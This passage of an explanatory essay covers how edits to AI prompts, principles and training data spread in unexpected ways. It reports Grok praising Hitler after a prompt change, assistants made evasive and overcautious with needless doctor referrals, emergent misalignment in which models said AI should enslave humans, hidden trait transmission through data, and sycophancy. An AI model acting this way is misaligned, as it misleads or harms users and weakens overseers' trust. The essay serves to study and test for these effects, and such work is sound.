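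A rise in one overall score can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the eight documents contain 40 private phrases. Under the old rules, the model finds 20 of them and wrongly marks 10 other phrases as private, for an F1 of 0.57. After an edit, it finds eight more private phrases, misses four that it used to find, and wrongly marks two more phrases. F1 rises to 0.63, so the edit stays, even though it exposes four phrases that were protected before. Thareja and colleagues warn that a new rule can conflict with existing ones and spoil results that were previously correct.

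### Two prompt changes that went wrong

Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated the code behind the Grok account that replies to users on X. By the next day, the account was praising Hitler. Chan calls the change unauthorized, but xAI describes it as an accident. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. *groks instructies*, a web page that reposts the full statement, lists eleven of them. Many were ordinary, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links.

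To find the cause, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and be engaging. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and also led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

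An instruction to match the tone of a post works well in a friendly conversation but encourages extremism among extremists, so an editor who imagined only ordinary posts could easily approve it. xAI says it normally tests the account's system prompt before a release, but this change still reached users. It was active for 16 hours before the company disabled Grok on X.

Grok read these instructions at the moment of use. xAI stressed that the language model itself had not changed and that other services using its models were unaffected. The incident is therefore good evidence that a few lines in a prompt can have wide effects, and that deleting them can remove those effects without retraining. It doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on the same sentences. xAI also published no figures from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether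 the three lines did harm only in combination.

Anthropic had a milder problem with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so the company added a line to the tool's system prompt. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests and released the change on April 16, 2026.

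Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company withdrew the prompt change on April 20. The new line concerned only length, but together with other prompt edits it had made the code worse. Anthropic had noticed that the model's wordiness also made it better at hard problems, which may explain why a line about length affected the code.

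Two earlier product changes had made some users unhappy. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints suggested a general decline and were hard to trace.

### One broad principle in training

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with specific and general principles isolated the effect of wording during training. Researchers had a grader judge the same pairs of answers under two sets of principles, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. The specific set targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The general set had nine slightly reworded versions of a single question about which answer was best for humanity.

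For some traits, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones. They worked worst on claims to a personal identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggested that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A developer who wanted to correct it would have done better with a principle specifically about it.

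The researchers also trained assistants with a general reward model built from 97,706 broader questions. As intended, these assistants expressed much less desire for power or survival. They also became neutral on almost every question of opinion, although none of the nine sentences mentions opinions. When asked about welcoming immigrants, one replied that it would not express a view on that topic.

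One of these assistants had a reward model trained without human labels for helpfulness. After about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, it became evasive and often told users to consult human experts, much like the needless referral to a doctor. The assistant whose reward model also learned from helpfulness labels did not become evasive, so the labels limited a side effect of the written principles.

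The experiment is old, and the general principles worked well only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Today's models may interpret a broad principle more sensibly. The researchers concluded that generalizing from a broad principle can produce unpredictable failures. Narrow rules can fail too. In the Model Spec Midtraining experiments, models twisted bare rules to justify harm.

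### Narrow training data with broad effects

Corrections to training data can spread in ways that are harder to anticipate, because there is no written principle to read. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without comments or explanations. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

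The trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They used a small set of selected questions, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

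In two control experiments, training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The same answers could therefore teach a model different things, depending on what they implied about the assistant's intentions. Labels that favor sending tired users to a doctor might likewise teach a model to be careful about health or to protect itself from blame, though no experiment has tested this.

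Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes one explanation, which is that models trained on different kinds of bad data develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment, and that this broad solution appears to be more stable than one limited to the training task.

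These findings don't show that correcting a few hundred labels in a large dataset is likely to corrupt a model. Betley and colleagues cite a study that mixed good examples with insecure code, and broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. It is riskier to make a quick repair by training a finished model only on a narrow batch of new examples, because no other data dilutes a flaw in that batch.

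Good behavior can also spread. In the same study, further training on a smaller number of harmless examples noticeably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples covered a different subject. A small set of good examples might therefore fix more than a developer expects, though this is no easier to predict than the harm.

These experiments trained models to imitate answers. For rewards, the best example is OpenAI's investigation of goblin mentions in its models' answers. The company had applied the faulty reward only to training examples with the "Nerdy" personality prompt, and that personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI found that as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

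Removing the visible mistakes may not be enough if a faulty model wrote the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. OpenAI's filter for creature words might similarly leave other traces of the habit. Having an unaffected model write the answers again would be safer, but more expensive.

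### Checking for side effects

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For the edited rule on referrals, one such test checks whether the assistant still sends people with chest pain to a doctor.

Yang and colleagues turned their four ethical principles into such a test. They reject a constitution if it lowers the model's score on any principle by more than 0.1, compared with using no constitution. From the remaining texts, they choose the one that does best on the developer's main priority. For Llama-3-8B, the WHO text fails the test, while the AMA text passes with an overall score of 1.67. Testing on only 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as testing on all 400 about 90% of the time.

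The method also picked the best constitution for three models that the researchers had not used to develop it. But this was an easy test, because the WHO text was best or tied for best every time, so always choosing it would have worked equally well.

A regression test with too few conversations can miss a serious side effect. If the rate of correct referrals for chest pain fell from 95% to 90%, random variation could easily hide the drop in a test of 30 conversations before the edit and 30 after, but not in a test of 1,000 before and 1,000 after.

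Testing many rules also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 225 clauses, as OpenAI did for the Model Spec, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless edit will trigger about 11 false alarms. Repeating the flagged tests with new conversations would remove most of these false alarms.

The type of bad answers can also change while their overall rate stays about the same. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. Matched models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost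 no misalignment. A developer could use the same design to compare a model trained on corrected labels with one trained on the originals.

The cost of each safeguard depends on whether the edit goes into a prompt or into training.

| Safeguard | Edit to a prompt | Edit to principles or labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove a line and repeat the tests | Remove a principle or batch of labels and train again |
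| Regression tests | Run them on the same model with both prompts | Run them on the models from before and after training |
| Staged release | Give a few users the new prompt | Give a few users the new model |
| Rollback | Restore the old prompt | Restore the old model and lose its other improvements |

After the problem with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to test every change to the tool's system prompt on each model separately. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also planned gradual releases and waiting periods. A gradual release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. If an edit causes a serious failure in one conversation in 10,000, releasing it to 1% of a million daily conversations would produce about one failure a day instead of 100. But someone still has to recognize the failure. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not stop its release,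 because many users liked the model.

A prompt is also easier to roll back. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. The company could not easily remove the habit from the model, so it added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The instruction served as a temporary patch for a training mistake, as OpenAI's prompt edit had for GPT-4o.

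All these safeguards can fail if the same mistake affects both the training and the tests. Suppose a grader treats ordinary tiredness as a sign of illness. It will reward needless referrals during training and then approve them in the regression tests. A separate set of human judgments, which the developer never uses to train the model or improve the grader, can reveal where the grader's scores differ from people's.

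Yang and colleagues checked their AI judges against three people, who independently scored 100 items. A single AI judge's scores correlated with the people's average at 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the panel of models. The people's agreement with one another, measured the same way, was 0.79. From this comparison, the researchers could see that using several judges helped a lot.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment is a clearer case of people catching a problem that an automated score missed. The evasive assistant scored as the least harmful of three on the automated measure. But crowdworkers comparing the assistants' answers rated it lower as its training continued, because the researchers had told them to penalize evasiveness. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers, without that instruction, had rewarded empty refusals. Human judgments are therefore a useful check only if the instructions given to the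 judges don't lead to the same mistake.

The sample also has to include the behavior that the edit might affect. If 1% of conversations concern minor health complaints, a random sample of 100 answers will include about one from those conversations. After changing the rule on referrals, a developer should add more conversations about health, including some in which a tired user does need a doctor.
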